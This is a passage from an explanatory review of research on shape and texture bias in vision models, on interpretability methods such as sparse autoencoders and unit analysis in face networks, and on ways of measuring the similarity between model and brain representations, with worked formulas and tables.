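The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A vision transformer and a simple network without any convolution also did better with texture alone, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The pictures were only 28 pixels across and much simpler than photographs, although Kayyam repeated the experiment with textured versions of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes. Some evidence also suggests that feedback isn't necessary for every kind of global perception. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that networks without feedback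 learned to link separate fragments into a contour, and did best with the contours that people find easiest. This depended on the curvature of the contours they trained on, so the training pictures mattered as well as the design.

### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues agree with several of Burgert and colleagues' objections to cue conflict, and add two about how researchers score it.

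One problem is that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. If a network identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, its shape preference is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures gets the same score. The score can also rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem by reducing the precision of the numbers stored inside ResNets from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate, but their measured preference for shape on the cue-conflict test grew.

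The other objection is that cue-conflict scores consider only a few of the categories a network can output. If its top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" isn't one of those few, the test records "cat". Across a range of CNNs, the top answer among all 1,000 categories matched the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so it usually matched neither.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten are categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten are ones they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image presents one cue in as pure a form as the researchers could manage. For each cue, they compute a *sensitivity* from the position *r* of the right answer in the network's ranking of all its categories:

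$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the right answer ranks first, second and fourth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. A network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. When precision was reduced, both sensitivities fell along with accuracy, which makes more sense than a growing preference for shape. The new images are also clearer. People's agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and CNNs' top answers were right for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

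The test also helps clarify whether more accurate networks prefer shape or texture, a question on which cue-conflict studies had given conflicting results. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to prefer texture, but among different designs trained the same way, the more accurate ones tended to prefer shape. With REFINED-BIAS, a stronger preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50s were also more sensitive to both cues, so getting better at shape didn't require getting worse at texture.

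REFINED-BIAS, however, measures how well a network can recognise some objects from shape alone and others from texture alone. The two cues never compete, so it doesn't measure preference in the original sense. We therefore can't infer from a score of 0.49 how ResNet-50 would classify a cat in elephant skin, or which cue it uses for an ordinary cat. REFINED-BIAS is better understood as measuring which cues a network is able to use, a third property alongside preference and reliance.

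### Two objects from the same pieces

None of these tests isolates global shape in a detailed picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) does so by rearranging the pieces of a picture. Sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so a viewer can tell which animal it is only from the arrangement.

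The researchers made each pair with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. Each time, the generator predicted how to make the picture look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program then put the pieces of the second prediction back in their original order and combined it with the first, so that the same pieces gradually formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

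A model's *configural shape score* is the percentage of pairs in which it identifies both pictures. With nine categories, guessing would score about 1/81, or 1.2%. A model that recognised the wolf from its fur would probably also call the elephant a wolf, and would get no credit for the pair. Unlike shape preference, the score can't rise just because a model gets worse at using texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. The best, which came close to human performance, were vision transformers trained either on captioned images or, through *self-supervised learning*, on images without labels.

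| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75% | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84% | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76% | 24% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 61% | 6% |

SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and similar accuracy on ImageNet, but they score very differently on the anagrams. They were trained with different goals and different data, and either or both could explain the gap. BagNet's low score suggests that the models can't solve the anagrams by using the borders between pieces.

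Across all the models, the configural score correlated at 0.64 with shape preference on cue-conflict images. Training on repainted photographs had greatly increased ResNet-50's shape preference, but it raised the configural score little or not at all. Networks trained this way had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning to use the overall arrangement.

The anagrams look like paintings, so a network trained on photographs might fail because of the style, even if it could use the arrangement of the pieces. Doshi and colleagues' analysis of the models' representations partly addresses this concern. In ResNet-50, which scored 17%, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar representations than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, which was trained with captions and scored 78%, similarity depended mostly on the pieces in the early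 layers, but only on the animal by the end. So ResNet-50 did encode the pieces, but it represented different arrangements of them similarly.

### How some models put the pieces together

In a vision transformer, *attention* controls how much information each patch of the image takes from the others. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2 to find out which exchanges between patches its configural score depended on. When they let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When they allowed only the more distant exchanges, the score hardly changed. These restrictions had less effect on the ordinary ViT-B/16, whose score was already low.

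A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated the information in each patch's representation about where the patch is from the information about what it contains. In the high-scoring models, position information stayed intact into the deeper layers, while the representation of each patch's content changed to reflect distant parts of the picture. For example, a dark curve might come to be represented as part of a trunk or a tail, depending on what surrounds it. This resembles holistic face processing, in which how people see one part of a face depends on the other parts, but it isn't evidence that the brain uses the same mechanism.

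These results support Kayyam's distinction between local contours and global shape, since ResNet-50 could use local contours without using global shape. But they count against the claim that global shape requires designs that don't yet exist, because standard transformers can do well on the anagrams after the right training. It is less clear whether a purely convolutional network could.

### Outlines, shading and unusual views

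Two studies from 2026 found that people still have an advantage when shape is the only useful cue.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) used three-dimensional computer models to make 120,000 images of objects with the wrong texture. The images showed the objects from many angles, with and without shading and shadows. People were much better than any of the networks tested at identifying the objects by shape. Shading narrowed the gap, which was widest when only the outer contour showed the shape.

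Shading helped people mainly with objects seen from an unusual angle, but it helped networks most with typical views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's 3D form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. That would explain why shading helps people most when the outline is least informative. Alternatively, the networks may have done so badly with unusual views that a little shading wasn't enough to help.

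Biyu He's group at New York University published the broader study in *iScience* in September 2026. According to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), the group separately altered the global shape, internal parts and texture of pictures of cats, cars and other objects, and showed them to people and more than 200 networks. When global shape was the only cue left, every network did worse than people. The German magazine Spektrum reports that AI models sometimes mistook manipulated pictures for crossword puzzles. This resembles VGG-19's "envelopes" and suggests that some errors were responses to the manipulation itself.

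No network matched people here, although the best ones came close on the anagrams. The anagrams are detailed paintings, and a model can use the details once it has worked out how they fit together. A bare outline has no such details and looks less like typical training images. Models can therefore be good at combining the parts of a detailed picture and still be worse than people at recognising an object from its outline.

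### Models trained with text

Models that learn from captions have done well in most of these comparisons. CLIP lost about as much accuracy as people did in each of Burgert and colleagues' tests, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were among the best at anagrams. Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Captions might encourage this preference by naming whole objects and scenes, but they can't be necessary for it, because Kim and colleagues also found it in DINOv2, which trained without text.

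Those experiments tested only the part of the model that processes images. Many vision-language models also contain a language model that answers questions about the image, so a user can ask for the shape or the texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), found that when shown cue-conflict images, such models chose the shape more often than their image-processing parts did alone. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the proportion of shape answers between 49% and 72%, and prompts generally steered the models towards texture more effectively than towards shape. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

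People were harder to steer with instructions than vision-language models. In Geirhos and colleagues' control experiments, telling people to answer by shape made almost no difference because they were already doing so, and telling them to answer by texture only partly worked. Since prompts can steer a vision-language model, its shape preference depends partly on the question, as did the answers about face-like objects in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Successful steering also shows that the model has encoded both shape and texture, since a prompt can't recover a texture that the image-processing part has discarded.

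## What interpretability finds inside vision models

Prompting a vision-language model can show that it has encoded both an object's shape and its texture, but not how it encodes them. To find out, *interpretability* researchers search the model's internal activity for features that a person can recognise, such as a pattern that appears whenever a picture contains a beard. They then try to find out what those features do.

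### Units that respond to particular people

The simplest thing to examine is a single *unit*, one of the numbers that a layer produces. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed VGG-Face 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*. They called a unit *identity-selective* if its response differed reliably from one celebrity to another. Some of these units responded strongly to a single celebrity, and others to several.

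A simple classifier could distinguish the celebrities using the activity of the identity-selective units, but not using that of the other units. This was almost guaranteed for the original photographs, because the researchers had sorted the units by whether they distinguished those celebrities. But the same units also distinguished 50 new people and, less accurately, cartoon, two-tone and upside-down versions of the original faces. They barely distinguished one kind of object from another.

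The researchers then switched off either the units that responded to one celebrity or those that responded to several, and the network still recognised people well. Switching off both groups did more harm, about as much as switching off a random 30% of units. Each group could therefore largely compensate for the loss of the other.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network with neurons. They recorded from 53 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and from 667 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of eight neurosurgical patients. Seventy-six of the human neurons responded differently to different celebrities. For each pair of celebrities, they measured how differently the neurons responded and how differently each layer of the network did. The differences in the monkey's responses matched those in the middle and later layers, while the differences in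 the patients' responses matched those in the later layers, and most closely in the output layer.

Some of the network's units and some of the patients' neurons also responded to several people who looked alike. To find such units, the researchers placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together, and looked for units that responded to one region. Of the units that responded to several celebrities, 25% in one late layer and 37% in another responded to a single region. Cao (2025) used a similar map, also built from a face network, to locate the regions that patients' neurons respond to.

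This matching geometry is only weak evidence of shared features, because celebrities who look alike usually resemble each other in many features at once.

A unit can be selective for a feature before the network has learned to use that feature. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* examined networks whose connections were still random and found that, on average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded more to faces than to other pictures. These *face-selective* units distinguished faces from objects, which is easier than distinguishing one person from another.

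### Directions across many units

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, argue against looking for meaning in single units. They studied the 512 units that make up a face network's embedding, using more than 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people. With only 16 units chosen at random, the network still scored 0.95 at matching faces, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With two units, it scored 0.72.

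Every unit helped tell people apart, and the units' responses were nearly uncorrelated, so each one added new information. On average, identity accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's response, while gender and head angle each accounted for less than 1%. Yet the researchers could use all 512 units together to predict gender correctly for 91% of photographs and head angle to within about 7 degrees.

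An invented example with two units shows how this is possible. Let *g* be a number that reflects the person's gender and *v* a number that reflects the angle of the head:

$$\text{unit 1} = g + v \qquad \text{unit 2} = g - v$$

Neither unit alone reveals *g* or *v*, because a high value could come from either quantity. But adding the units gives 2*g*, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2*v*. Each of these combinations is a *direction* in the space of possible activity, and a direction can have a clear meaning even if no single unit does.

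Parde and colleagues looked for directions with principal component analysis, which ranks them by how much the embeddings vary along each one. Identity was mainly in the directions with the most variation, gender in the next, and viewpoint in those after that, while every individual unit mixed all three.

The team, which included Alice O'Toole and Carlos Castillo, attributes this to the training objective. A face network is trained to tell different people apart, and rotating all its embeddings together wouldn't affect how well it does this, so training doesn't push readable properties to line up with individual units. On this view, we shouldn't expect to find a unit for thick eyebrows, and high-level face codes can't be understood as a list of interpretable features.

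The evidence is strong against interpretable units but weaker against interpretable directions, since gender and viewpoint each had its own direction. However, gender and viewpoint accounted for only a tiny part of each unit's activity. The much larger part that separated individuals, which matters most for face recognition, remained unexplained.

The same argument applies to brain recordings. Someone who recorded from these 512 units as if they were neurons would find that they responded to identity and would probably miss gender and viewpoint. This objection applies less to the distances between faces that Wang and colleagues compared, because rotating the embeddings doesn't change them.

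### How a sparse autoencoder works

Principal component analysis cannot find more directions than there are units. Many researchers suspect that models encode far more features than they have units by using each unit for several features, which they call *superposition*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network meant to separate these features. It converts a model's activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list.

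Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, define theirs as follows:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the vision transformer's activity for one patch of an image, and *f*(*x*) is the longer list, with one number for each internal feature. The table of weights *W*<sub>enc</sub> converts activity into features, and *W*<sub>dec</sub> converts features back into activity. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction for one feature. The two *b*'s are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activity.

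Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. *S* is a penalty for using many features, which during training is the sum of their values. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is 0.1, a version that rebuilds the activity with an error of 0.02, using features that sum to 1.3, scores 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15. A more accurate version, with an error of 0.01 and features that sum to 2.1, scores 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22, so training favours the first.

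The objective has no term for human judgment or meaning. Researchers hope that a short list of active features will be easier to understand, but they have to check whether it is.

### Testing what a named feature does

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues found a "Brazil" feature in CLIP that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2, which was trained without text, also responded to Brazilian pictures, but among ImageNet photographs it responded most strongly to lamps. They infer that captions teach a model about culture in a way that images alone do not. The researchers found these features by inspection, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

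A name describes what activates a feature, which may have no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, Stevens and colleagues:

1. convert the activity into features and rebuild it;
2. record what the rebuilt version got wrong;
3. change the value of one feature;
4. rebuild the activity with the changed value;
5. add back the error recorded in step 2;
6. compare the model's output with its original output.

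Step 5 matters because a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activity perfectly. Without this step, the output might change because of lost detail rather than the feature.

When the researchers altered features for bird markings, the predicted species changed in the expected way. In a system that labels every region of a picture, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while leaving the other labels in place. Editing features is like erasing the copyright tag from a horse photograph, except that the change is made inside the model. It supports a causal claim that a gallery of pictures can't. It also has a similar limit to editing photographs, because a strong enough change can produce activity that no real image would.

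### Sparse autoencoders in face networks

Few researchers have applied these methods to faces. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on about 17 million embeddings from each of four face recognition networks, including CNNs and a vision transformer. They describe interpretability work on biometric systems as limited and name one close precedent, FaceMINT, which depends largely on people inspecting the features by hand.

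To find a feature for a concept such as "wearing a baseball hat", they use a vision-language model to pick out photographs that clearly show the concept and others that clearly don't. They then score each feature:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{share of photographs with the concept that activate it} - \text{share without the concept that do}$$

If a feature is active in 70% of photographs with hats and 10% of those without, its selectivity is 0.6. The researchers also check that the photographs that activate the feature most strongly show hats.

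The researchers then move a face's embedding along the feature's direction, and a separate program draws a face from the result. If the person in the drawing has gained a hat, the feature probably encodes hats. The drawing program might add details of its own, so for one network they compared two drawing programs.

Todorov and colleagues found many features they could edit in this way with a negligible effect on whether the embedding still matched the same person. This suggests that a face network can encode a hat or a beard without relying on it much to identify someone, although a small enough edit in any direction would also leave the match intact. We therefore have better evidence about what these networks encode than about which internal features determine a match. Nobody seems to have used sparse autoencoders to test whether the features that Abudarham and Yovel identified, such as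 lip and eyebrow thickness, have internal counterparts that determine a match.

### Larger models were no easier to understand

An internal feature is useful as an explanation only if people can understand it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood 767 single units from nine models. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more.

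With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, a CNN from almost a decade earlier. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters, while the largest model had 89 million. Units were also no easier to understand in models whose decisions were more like people's.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could by choosing the two new pictures from among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When they used slightly less extreme pictures instead, accuracy fell sharply. People had learned to recognise the pictures that activated a unit most, but they had a poor grasp of how it usually responded.

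Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem when they repeated the task with pictures from the middle of the activation range in place of the strongly activating examples. These pictures reveal almost nothing about the unit, but people still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the picture that looked like the weakly activating examples. The order of the two models reversed when their scores were measured against these baselines instead of 50%.

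### Locating and naming features

To avoid this problem, Colin and colleagues asked people either to point to a feature or to describe it. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants about features from six vision transformers. Two of the models learned from labelled images. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were *foundation models*, which are trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks.

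The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last layer, which gave 7,680 features for every model except the smallest. They picked one photograph from each of 559 categories and used the three features that seemed most important for the model's answer. They estimated importance mathematically without switching the features off, so unlike Stevens and colleagues, they did not run a causal test.

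For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activated it strongly, nine photographs that did the same, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In the location task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The score depends on *p*, the share of pixels with less heat than the one they clicked, and *m*, the same share for a pixel of average heat. For a click on a hotter than average pixel, it is

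$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

If *m* is 0.6 and someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others, the score is 0.875. A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, whether the heat is concentrated or spread out.

In the naming task, participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the photographs (*plausibility*). A description of the wrong feature scores about 0.19 on this measure. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions were (*agreement*).

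| Model | Training | Location (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

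All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled data, on location, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on location and agreement. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they understood the features.

Some of the gap depends on how the researchers made the heatmaps. When they scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from about 6 points to 1.4, and the smaller model trained on labels fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The low scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 depend less on the method. The data may also favour models trained to name labelled objects, because the photographs and the importance estimates came from ImageNet.

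Sparse autoencoders also add uncertainty, because the features they find vary between training runs. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only 50% to 84% of the original features had a close counterpart. Excluding the unmatched features changed each model's location score by at most about 3 points, so the main comparison didn't depend on them. But a feature that appears in only one of two runs is hard to regard as a basic part of the model.

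High scores would also not mean that people and models use the same features, because the experiment measures only whether people can understand a model's features. People could easily locate and name an internal feature for copyright tags, but they don't use copyright tags to recognise horses. Conversely, people recognise their friends by features they can rarely name.

### What predicted the scores

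Colin and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why some models scored higher. The best predictor was *locality*, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is. They computed it from each heatmap:

$$\text{locality} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here *n* is the number of pixels, ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of their heat values, and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For an image of four pixels, locality is 1 if one pixel has all the heat, 0.59 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do. Across the six models, locality correlated with location scores at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82.

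This makes sense, since an eye is easier to point to and describe than something spread across half the picture. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood that unit. They studied single units rather than sparse autoencoder features and measured concentration differently, which may explain the conflict. Locality might also matter mainly as a sign of some other difference between the six models.

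Locality may be at odds with doing well on visual anagrams, another human-like ability. SigLIP and DINOv2 had the lowest location scores here but did far better on the anagrams than an ordinary ViT-B. Features that reflect the whole arrangement of a picture may be harder to locate.

The other predictor was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The researchers measured it with an odd-one-out task, in which people pick the least similar of three pictures. On one dataset, this agreement had a correlation of about 0.85 with all three scores. On another, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71, which could easily be chance with six models.

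Agreement about finer similarities, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, didn't predict the scores, perhaps partly because the models hardly differed on it. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that the same six models ranged from 83.5% to 87.8% on fine similarities and from 40.8% to 50.7% on broad ones. The overlap between the image regions that a model used and those that people used didn't predict the scores either. A model can use the same part of an image as a person and still encode it in a way that people find hard to understand.

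Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance, but six models are too few to show this. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the experiment would miss most moderate relationships. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at dividing pictures into labelled regions was −0.77, which hints that better models may be harder to understand. The safer conclusion is that better performance didn't make these models easier to understand, which matches what Zimmermann and colleagues found.

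### Whether training on human judgments helps

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested more directly whether making a model more human-like would make its features clearer, which a comparison of existing models can't show. They used the location task with 119 participants to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments.

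| Model | Agreement with human judgments | Location | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 with extra training | 95.5% | 86.8% | 77% |

The extra training raised the location score by almost 16 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7. Both versions of DINOv2 started from the same model, so comparing them gives better evidence that the training caused the change than a correlation across six different models does.

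This result is puzzling because the training used judgments of fine similarity, which hadn't predicted the scores across models. But those six models covered a range of only about four points, and the extra training took DINOv2 well beyond it. Another explanation is that the retrained model's features were more local. They covered smaller areas and appeared to use less of the surrounding scene, which would make them easier to find and could also explain the lost accuracy. If so, the features became clearer because they were simpler, and not necessarily because they were closer to the ones people use.

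## Measuring how similar two representations are

Scores such as DINOv2's agreement with human judgments compare a model with people, or with a brain, without measuring which features each relies on. One score can summarise thousands of images, and researchers use these scores to rank dozens of models at once. But researchers can calculate them in several ways, and two models with the same score can represent images quite differently.

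### Comparing distances

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares the geometry of two systems' representations, meaning which images each system represents as alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared two sets of relations among the same objects instead of comparing the representations directly. In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the version that neuroscientists now use.

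The researcher shows the same images to both systems and, within each system, measures the distance between its representations of every two images. A common choice is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the pattern of activity for image *i*, and *r* is the correlation between two patterns. The distance is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites. These distances fill a table with a row and a column for each image. With *n* images there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs, so four images give six pairs and 707 images give almost 250,000.

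The researcher then correlates the two systems' tables:

$$\text{RSA score} = \text{corr}\big(d^{\,\text{brain}}_{ij},\; d^{\,\text{model}}_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

To compare a model with human judgments, the researcher replaces the brain's distances with people's ratings of how different the images look. It is common to correlate the ranks of the pairs instead of the distances themselves. If there are *m* pairs, and δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation is

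$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

In this invented example, people and two models rank six pairs of pictures from most alike (1) to least alike (6).

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and zebra | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Car and bus | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse and car | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Horse and bus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Zebra and car | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Zebra and bus | 6 | 6 | 5 |

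Model A swaps the ranks of the two most similar pairs, and model B swaps those of the two least similar. In both cases Σδ² is 2, so each model correlates with people at 1 − 12/210, or 0.943, but the models correlate with each other at only 0.886. For face recognition, model A's mistake would probably be worse, because the hard decisions involve faces that look alike. An RSA score also doesn't show whether two systems give the same wrong answers, which researchers measure separately as *error consistency*.

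The result can depend on the choice of distance. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1, so the formula above puts them at distance 0, but the straight-line distance between them is 3.7. A researcher therefore has to decide whether two images that excite the same neurons to different degrees should count as alike.

### Predicting brain activity

*Linear prediction* tests whether a weighted sum of a model's activity can predict the response of a neuron, or of a small region in a brain scan. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) used it for the *fusiform face area*, a human brain region that responds strongly to faces. The numbers in a model don't match up one to one with those measured in a brain, just as the numbers in two networks' embeddings don't match up with each other, so the researchers fitted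 a map from the model's activity to the brain's responses.

For image *i*, the predicted response is

$$\hat{y}_i = w \cdot x_i + b$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the model's activity, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The researcher chooses *w* and *b* to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty for large weights, which is needed because there are often more weights than images. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used 5,919 numbers from each model layer to predict responses to 1,000 short videos. Without a penalty, that many weights could fit the responses almost perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new videos.

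Researchers therefore score the predictions on images they left out of the fitting:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

If a neuron's responses to three new images are 2, 4 and 6, and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, *R*² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Always predicting the average response would score 0.

RSA and linear prediction can give different results for the same model. Suppose a brain area encodes only a person's age, while a network has one unit that encodes age and 999 that encode lighting. Linear prediction can give nearly all the weight to the age unit and produce a high score. RSA includes every unit, so lighting would dominate the distances between the network's representations and the score would be low. Linear prediction is therefore better for testing whether a model contains some information, and RSA for testing whether that information shapes the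 distances between its representations. Neither method shows whether the model uses the information to reach its answer.

Brain recordings also have a noise ceiling, because they vary even when the image stays the same. Researchers often estimate it by testing how well half of a person's recordings predict the other half. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues for also testing how well one person's brain predicts another's. This number is usually lower, and papers tend to report it only in their supplements. A model passes the proposed test if it resembles a brain as closely as other brains do.

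With linear prediction, the best models that Höfling and colleagues tested reached or beat this benchmark in almost every visual area. The models have an advantage as predictors because their activity doesn't contain the noise found in a person's scan, so this result doesn't show that they are more like a human brain than another human brain is. When the researchers predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine, which removes much of the noise, the benchmark was substantially higher.

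### The odd one out

Behaviour is easier to collect than brain recordings. The largest set of similarity judgments comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues used these photographs in the odd-one-out task and gathered about 4.7 million answers, covering less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible trios.

The third picture affects which two seem most alike. An orange and a basketball go together when the third picture is a lamp, but not when it is a banana, because the orange and banana are both fruit. Over many trios, the answers reveal similarities in both appearance and category.

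Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe how to get the same kind of answer from a model. If *S* is the similarity between two of its representations, the probability that it picks *a* from the trio *a*, *b*, *c* is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The more alike *b* and *c* are, the more likely the model is to pick *a*. *T* sets how random the choices are. Suppose the orange and the basketball have a similarity of 2, while the lamp has a similarity of 1 with the orange and 0 with the basketball. The model picks the lamp 67% of the time when *T* is 1 and 87% of the time when *T* is 0.5.

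People often disagree on this task. When thirty people judged the same 1,000 trios, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other 29 only 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so a model that correctly predicts 60% of answers is about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the 67.8% ceiling.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the task to find out why a model and people disagree. They treated VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, as another participant and generated its answers to 20 million trios. They then looked for a short list of properties that would explain people's answers, and did the same for the network's. An object gets a value of zero or more on each property, and most of its values are close to zero.

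The human answers needed 68 properties and the network's needed 70. Two raters judged that most of the human properties concerned what an object is or what it is for. More of the network's properties concerned appearance, such as "round", "green" or "stringy", or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same pattern. A direct comparison showed that some of the network's properties matched human ones only approximately, though they had seemed to match when the researchers looked at the top few pictures.

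The difference could partly reflect the task, since people could use what they knew about the objects, while VGG-16 had learned only to sort photographs into categories. A model trained with captions might put more weight on meaning.

### Faces in models and brains

In two experiments with faces, the layers that best matched the brain were in the middle of a network, before the layers that are best at telling people apart.

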